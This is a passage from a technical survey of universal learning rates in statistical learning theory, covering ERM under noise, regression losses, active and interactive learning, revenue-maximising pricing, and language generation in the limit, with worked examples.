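If H has no infinite star-eluder sequence, the logarithmic factor disappears. Take n + 1 examples, and mark each one that some member of H misclassifies while classifying all the others correctly. An ERM rule trained on n of them can err on the remaining one only if it is marked. If there are never more than s marked examples, the expected error is at most s/(n + 1). For thresholds on the real line, s is 2, since only the nearest example on each side of the threshold can be marked. For intervals with all labels 0, every example is marked. In general, it is enough for the number of marked examples to become bounded after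 finitely many examples, which adds an exponentially small term to the error.

The marked examples form what Hanneke and Xu call a star set, and the star number of H is the size of its largest star set. In the uniform theory, a class of finite VC dimension has ERM rate 1/n if the star number is finite and log(n)/n if it is infinite. Hanneke and Xu give a counterexample showing that this does not hold for universal rates. Its domain consists of groups of 1, 2, 3, … points, and each function equals 1 at a single point of one group and on all smaller groups, and 0 elsewhere. The class has star sets of every finite size, but in the large ones nearly all the labels are 0, and only finitely many functions are consistent with an example labeled 0. If all labels are 1, no star set has more than two points. The universal ERM rate is therefore 1/n, although the uniform rate is log(n)/n.

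Some of the constants also depend only on the class. Hanneke and Xu define the VC-eluder dimension as the largest d for which H has an infinite VC-eluder sequence with d points in every group. If d is finite, every ERM rule has expected error at most 28d·log₂(n)/n plus an exponentially small term, and some ERM rule has expected error at least d/(18n) for infinitely many n on some distribution. For example, let H contain every function that equals 1 on some subset of 50 special points and at exactly one positive integer. The VC dimension is 51, but d = 1, because the data eventually determine the labels of the special points.

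### ERM on noisy data

Hanneke and Xu (2025) showed that when labels may be noisy, the excess error of the worst ERM rule has three possible rates. It decays exponentially for finite classes, faster than 1/√n for infinite classes of finite VC dimension, and arbitrarily slowly for classes of infinite VC dimension. The second group includes both the classes with rate 1/n and those with rate log(n)/n without label noise.

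ERM can still be slower than the best learner. Thresholds on the positive integers allow near-exponential rates, but the worst ERM rule achieves only a super-root rate. The lower bound uses an eluder sequence whose labels slightly favor the target. Other learners can default to the target's label when the evidence is weak, but ERM has to follow the majority in the sample. Its rate is then only slightly faster than 1/√n, for the same reason as on a branch of an infinite Littlestone tree.

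Hanneke and Xu also wanted to know which target functions are easy for ERM. Without noise, the answer depends on the sequences labelled by the target. With noise, a distribution can have several targets, meaning optimal functions that members of H approximate. Let the objects be 0, 1, 2, …, give the object 0 probability ½, and let every object have label 1 with probability 0.4. The class H contains three kinds of function:

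- g equals 1 only at 0;
- g′ equals 0 at 0 and 1 everywhere else;
- fᵢ, for each i ≥ 1, equals 1 at 0 and at i.

Both g and g′ have error 0.5, the lowest in H, and fᵢ has error 0.5 + 0.2·P(i), where P(i) is the probability of i. ERM can output an fᵢ whose i is missing from the sample, and its excess error then does not decrease exponentially, even though no infinite eluder sequence follows g′.

A correct criterion for a target must therefore involve distributions. The rate is exponential if, on every distribution with that target, every non-optimal member of H has error at least some positive gap above the optimum. If this fails, the rate is super-root if, on each such distribution, the members whose error is within some positive distance of the optimum form a class of finite VC dimension. Hanneke and Xu prove this for classes with the universal Glivenko-Cantelli property. They concede that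 the conditions are contrived, since checking them means examining every distribution with that target.

Their cleaner account replaces the target with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which predicts the more likely label of each object and need not be in H or close to it. Over all distributions for which a given classifier h is Bayes-optimal, the worst ERM rule has an exponential rate if H has no infinite eluder sequence labelled by h. The rate is super-root if H has such a sequence but no infinite VC-eluder sequence labelled by h, and arbitrarily slow otherwise. In the example, the Bayes-optimal classifier is 0 everywhere, and the functions fᵢ make the points 1, 2, 3, … with label 0 an eluder sequence.

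For thresholds on the positive integers, every point in an infinite eluder sequence must have label 0, because a label of 1 is consistent with only finitely many thresholds. ERM therefore has an exponential rate, even with noise, when the likelier label is 1 from some integer on, but only a super-root rate when the likelier label is 0 at infinitely many integers.

### Other ways to fit the data

The upper bounds hold for any procedure that outputs a member of H with the fewest training errors, however it breaks ties. The lower bounds are for the ERM rule with the worst tie-breaking, and another ERM rule for the same class may have a much faster rate.

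For the class whose functions cover at least half of a block, a randomized ERM rule can learn at an exponential rate. When all n labels are 0, it picks one of the blocks n + 1, …, n + 2ⁿ uniformly at random and puts 1s on all of its unseen points. Each of these blocks is more than half unseen, so the output belongs to the class and fits the data. The probabilities of the 2ⁿ blocks add up to at most 1, so the expected error from these 1s is at most 2⁻ⁿ. Once an example with label 1 appears, the block is known, and the error falls to zero when the sample contains every point of positive probability in that block. This rule has no practical use, but it shows that one ERM rule can be exponential on a class where another is arbitrarily slow.

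Even among natural rules that fit the data, the choice of rule can change the rate. For thresholds on the real line with a margin, the midpoint rule's error falls exponentially. Placing the threshold at the smallest example labelled 1 also fits the data, but if the examples labelled 1 are spread evenly from the edge of the gap, the error falls only as 1/n. After 200 examples it is about 0.005, compared with at most 0.00007 for the midpoint rule in the earlier example.

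Hanneke and Xu motivate their work with logistic regression, support vector machines and gradient descent. These methods minimize loss functions other than the number of training errors, often make more training errors than necessary, and choose systematically among good fits, so an infinite VC dimension does not show that any of them is slow. When the VC dimension is infinite, though, fitting the data cannot by itself guarantee a rate, so a guarantee has to use how the method picks its classifier.

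The 2024 paper leaves open what rates the best ERM rule can achieve, and the 2025 paper raises the same question for learners that must output a member of H but need not minimize training error. For the class of functions that equal 1 at exactly one point, Hanneke and Xu report that such a learner can achieve near-exponential rates under noise, while the worst ERM rule achieves only super-root rates.

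## Regression, chosen queries and pricing

Yes-or-no classification from random examples has three possible optimal rates without noise and four with it. Universal rates can also be defined for other learning problems. Several of these have equally few possible optimal rates, though the rates differ. One form of regression, however, has infinitely many.

### Two ways to measure a numerical error

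In regression, the learner predicts a number. Attias, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Rates for Regression*, study noise-free labels between 0 and 1 and measure error in two ways. The absolute loss is the average distance between the prediction and the true label. The cut-off loss at scale γ is the probability that this distance exceeds γ. A predictor that is always off by 0.01 has an absolute loss of 0.01 and a cut-off loss of zero at γ = 0.05.

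For a fixed γ, the cut-off loss has three possible rates: e⁻ⁿ, 1/n up to logarithmic factors, and arbitrarily slow. In a γ-Littlestone tree, the two branches of every node have labels that differ by at least γ. If there is no infinite γ-Littlestone tree, the rate is exponential. An infinite tree at scale 2γ rules out an exponential rate, because no single prediction is within γ of two labels that are more than 2γ apart.

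Another tree, with nodes of growing size, marks the boundary between near-linear and arbitrarily slow rates. Each node holds a set of points and a finite list of labellings. For any tie-breaking rule fixed in advance, at least one labelling on the list makes the one-inclusion predictor err by more than γ on at least a third of the points.

The learners resemble those for classification but take the median of the batch predictions instead of a majority vote. If more than half of the predictions are within γ of the true label, so is the median. The proof for arbitrarily slow rates differs from the one for two labels, where a random branch of the tree is hard for every learner. In regression, the hard labelling depends on how the learner breaks ties, so Attias and colleagues fix the learner first and then choose, node by node, a labelling on which it fails.

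### Why the absolute loss allows infinitely many rates

Under the absolute loss, the loss from a mistake equals its size, which can shrink along a tree. The rate is exponential exactly when H has no infinite Littlestone tree with two different labels at each node, however close together they are. If H has an infinite γ-Littlestone tree for some γ > 0, no learner can achieve a rate faster than 1/n. If H has infinite trees but the gaps between labels shrink to zero in all of them, the optimal rate can be o(1/n). Like a super-root rate, this is faster than 1/n on every distribution, but the improvement has no margin fixed in advance.

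One example is a class built from the paths through an infinite tree, as in the section on arbitrarily slow rates, but with one point at each node. Each function labels the point at level k of its path ½ + 2⁻ᵏ or ½ − 2⁻ᵏ, and labels every point off the path ½. The learner again fills in the labels above the deepest sample point whose label is not ½, and predicts ½ elsewhere. It errs only on the part of the path below that point, and this part has probability of order 1/n. The errors there shrink as the learner sees deeper points, so the loss is o(1/n).

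To see why no fixed faster rate holds, take the target 1/(n log₂ n). Let the path's point at level k have probability 1/nₖ, where nₖ = 2^(2ᵏ), and give the root the rest. After nₖ examples, there is a constant chance that the learner has seen nothing at level k or below. In that case, its expected error at level k is at least 2⁻ᵏ, which adds a loss of order 2⁻ᵏ/nₖ = 1/(nₖ log₂ nₖ). This happens at sample sizes 16, 256, 65,536, about 4.3 billion, and so on.

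Classes built from blocks of points can have slower rates. Attias and colleagues prove that for every non-increasing rate R for which n·R(n) never decreases, some class is learnable at rate R but not at any fixed rate that is o(R(n)). For R(n) = 1/√n, the blocks can have 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 points and so on. Each function in the class labels every point in a block of k points either ½ − 1/√k or ½ + 1/√k, so the labels are 0.4 or 0.6 in the smallest block and 0.49 or 0.51 in the next.

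A learner can store the labels it has seen and predict ½ elsewhere. Blocks with more than n points together add at most 1/√n to the expected loss, because all their labels are within 1/√n of ½. In a block of k ≤ n points, the unseen points have expected probability at most k/(en), so the block adds at most √k/(en). The total expected loss is below 1.5/√n.

The lower bound construction gives each block a probability p, spread evenly over its points, and sets each label by a coin toss. After k examples, at least about a third of a block of k points is unseen, and the learner's loss is at least about p/(3√k). As in the lower bound for noisy data, p must go to zero along the sequence of blocks, so the bound gets arbitrarily close to order 1/√n without reaching it.

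At any fixed γ, only finitely many points in the tree class or the block class have labels more than γ apart, so the cut-off loss falls at least exponentially for both classes. Attias and colleagues report that the two losses have the same rates in PAC theory. They did not find a full classification for the absolute loss, partly because the best uniform rates were unknown. Their trees also apply to the squared loss. For that loss, Q-aggregation combines uniform and exponential guarantees on finite classes, even with noise.

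### Asking any yes-or-no question

Unlabelled objects are often plentiful while labels are hard to get. In interactive learning, the learner has unlimited unlabelled objects, and n is the number of questions it asks an expert who knows the labels. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues, in *Universal Rates for Interactive Learning* (2022), allow any yes-or-no question. The possible rates are arbitrarily fast, e⁻ⁿ and arbitrarily slow. "Arbitrarily fast" means that for every rate function R, some learner achieves R.

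A class's rate here again depends on the two trees from the original trichotomy. Classes with a passive rate of 1/n improve to e⁻ⁿ because each query can halve the set of possible labellings. For example, intervals on the real line can label about a million points in about 5.5 × 10¹¹ ways. This is less than 2⁴⁰, so the learner can find all the labels with 40 questions, each asking whether the true labelling is in one half of those that remain. The one-inclusion predictor, trained on these labelled points, then has expected error of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 40 random labelled examples, the bound on its expected error is about 0.05.

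For a general class without an infinite VCL tree, the learner uses half of its questions to get labels and builds pattern-avoidance functions from them. It then runs the halving search on the labellings that these functions allow.

No learner can achieve a faster than exponential rate on such classes if they have an infinite Littlestone tree. For thresholds with objects uniform on [0, 1], n answers allow at most 2ⁿ different outputs, so if the true threshold is also uniform, the average error is at least 2⁻ⁿ/4. With an infinite VCL tree, questions do not help, because a node can hold far more independent labels than n answers can reveal.

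Thresholds on the positive integers show how a rate can be arbitrarily fast. The learner collects m unlabelled integers and requests the labels of the distinct ones in increasing order until it gets a 1. If the true threshold is t, this takes at most t requests. This finds the smallest positive point among all m integers, as m labelled examples would, so the expected error is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, where p is the probability of the smallest possible positive point. Since unlabelled objects don't count towards n, m can grow arbitrarily fast with n. For p = 0.05 and t = 20, 20 requests and 10,000 unlabelled integers give an error of at most about 10⁻²²³, whereas the same bound for 20 random labelled examples is 0.36.

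In general, the learner runs the online learner on every possible labelling of batches of unlabelled points. It ranks the resulting classifiers so that the position of a correct one depends on the distribution but not on n. It then compares the first √n classifiers in pairs, querying the label of a point on which the two disagree. If the learner is also given the distribution of the points, it reaches error exactly zero after finitely many queries.

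### Asking only for labels

The learner that achieves arbitrarily fast rates uses only label queries, but the halving search needs more general ones. In *Universal Rates for Active Learning* (2024), Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues determine the rates when the learner can request labels only for objects it has seen and must fix in advance how many unlabelled objects it will use.

There are now four rates, and a star tree marks the new boundary. Its nodes hold 1, 2, 3, … labelled points. A node with k points has k branches, each flipping the label of one point and keeping the others. For every finite path, some member of H must agree with the labels along it.

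| Infinite trees | Example | Random examples | Label queries | Any yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Littlestone tree | thresholds on the positive integers | e⁻ⁿ | arbitrarily fast | arbitrarily fast |
| Littlestone, no star tree | intervals on the real line | 1/n | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ |
| Star tree, no VCL tree | half-spaces in the plane | 1/n | o(1/n) | e⁻ⁿ |
| VCL tree | all functions on the positive integers | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

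For intervals, the learner queries random objects until it finds a positive one, then locates both ends by bisection. If the interval has probability 0.01, finding a positive object takes about 100 queries, and after that every two queries halve the remaining uncertainty. The uniform rate is only 1/n, because n queries can easily miss an interval of probability 1/n.

Half-spaces are harder because a straight line can separate any single point on a circle from all the others. If k points on the circle all have label 0, except perhaps one, a learner that makes fewer than k/2 queries misses the exception at least half of the time. A node of k points with total probability p can therefore add an error of order p/k at a sample size of order k. Since p must go to zero along a branch, the lower bound stays just below order 1/n. The number of unlabelled objects must be fixed in advance so that the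 proof can make deeper nodes too rare to appear among them.

The matching upper bound extends Hanneke's 2012 result that label queries give an error of o(1/n) on every realizable distribution if H has finite VC dimension. The obvious strategy of querying every object on which the remaining classifiers disagree can fail. For example, if H consists of the intervals and all labels are 0, then for any new object x, some remaining interval contains x and another does not, so the learner queries everything.

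Hanneke's algorithm also considers another random object z. Before x has a label, the remaining intervals can give almost every z either label. Giving x label 0 barely changes this, but label 1 would leave only tiny intervals around x, which cannot reach most z, so the algorithm infers label 0 without a query. In general, it checks how often the remaining classifiers shatter k random objects, and queries x only if they shatter these objects together with x at least half as often. Otherwise it infers the label that leaves more of the sets shattered. For the right k, the share of objects that need a query goes to zero. The number of correct labels the learner gets from n queries therefore grows faster than n, and a passive learner trained on them has error o(1/n).

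The 2024 paper extends this idea to all classes without an infinite VCL tree by applying it to partial concept classes. Its algorithm plays the VCL game on about √n batches, each yielding one partial class. Running a separate active learner for each partial class would exceed the budget, so a single learner averages the shattering probabilities over all of them.

### Setting a price

In the pricing problem, a seller offers one item to one buyer. If the buyer's value v is random, a price p earns p·P(v ≥ p) on average. The seller sees n past values and picks a price, and the error is the best possible revenue minus the expected revenue of that price. The rate depends on which distributions of v are possible, since the problem has no concept class. Hanneke and colleagues (2026) found the following rates when the best revenue is finite.

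| Distribution of the buyer's value | Rate |
|---|---|
| Finitely many possible values | e⁻ⁿ |
| Separate values with no limit point, such as whole cents, and a best price exists | e^(−ψ(n)) for every ψ(n) = o(n) |
| Bounded values | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| A best price exists, with no other restriction | any rate slower than n^(−1/2), such as ln(n)/√n |
| No restriction, so that prices may only approach the best revenue | arbitrarily slow |

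In the last case, suppose that v takes only the values 1, 2, 4, …, with P(v ≥ 2ʲ) = (2 − 2⁻ʲ)/2ʲ for j = 0, 1, 2, …. Charging 1, 2, 4, … then gives expected revenue of 1, 1.5, 1.75, …, which approaches 2 but never reaches it. To come within 0.001 of the best revenue, the seller must charge at least 1,024, a price that about one buyer in 512 would accept.

The proof for arbitrarily slow rates fixes the learner, then picks the values one at a time. Each new value is higher than any price the learner is likely to set after n examples, and so rare that the sample probably does not contain it. Every price below that value earns at most 2 − R(n). Even so, the seller's revenue converges to the best possible if the seller considers only prices up to ln n and sets the one with the highest revenue on the sample.

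When a best price exists, such a cap gives the rates near n^(−1/2), because the cap can grow arbitrarily slowly and, once it exceeds the best price, the error is at most of order the cap divided by √n.

Without a cap, choosing the price with the highest revenue on the sample can leave an expected error that does not tend to 0. Let the value be 4ᵏ with probability (3/8)/4ᵏ for k = 1, 2, 3, …, and 1 otherwise. The price 1 earns 1 on average, and every higher price earns at most ½. Among 4ᵏ examples, for large k, at least two have value 4ᵏ or more with probability about 0.09. The price 4ᵏ then earns an average of at least 2 on the sample, so the seller picks a price above 1 and loses at least ½. The expected error is therefore at least about 0.045 at infinitely many sample sizes.

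A rule with a near-exponential rate avoids this by moving to a higher price only if that price beats every lower one on the sample by a margin that shrinks as n grows, much like the tolerance in Hanneke and Moran's learner for noisy data. For bounded values, the cap is unnecessary, and the simple rule is optimal. The lower bound for this case again uses a random path through an infinite binary tree, whose nodes are values between ½ and 1. A coin toss at each node decides whether the best price lies to its left or right.

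### Generating new strings

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, model a language as an infinite set of strings. The learner knows a countable list of languages and sees n random examples from a distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the strings of one of them. If the task is to output a new string from that language, then for every list some learner's probability of failure falls exponentially with n, whereas in binary classification an exponential rate is not possible for every class.

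Identifying the language can be impossible. Suppose the strings are the non-zero integers, language i contains all the negative integers and 1, …, i, and one further language contains every string. A new negative integer is always a correct output. But any finite sample from the full language also fits language i for every large enough i, so no learner can reliably tell the full language from the others.

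Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that a learner can identify the languages on a list if each language has a finite subset that is not contained in any other listed language lying within it. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the rate for such lists is near-exponential. For any other list, every learner has some distribution on which its probability of failure does not go to zero. The rate for identifiable lists falls short of exactly exponential because the learner sees no strings from outside the language, so it cannot test its guesses to find a good batch size and has to let the batches grow slowly.

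The same division holds for generators that must be able to produce every unseen string of the language and nothing else. The impossibility result applies to generators for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output, including all those that write one token at a time.

*Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) drops the assumption that the data come from a listed language. The learner then has to name a language that contains as much of the data's probability as possible. The rate is near-exponential if some language on the list attains the maximum. If the languages only approach it, some lists require arbitrarily slow rates, as pricing does when no price attains the best revenue.
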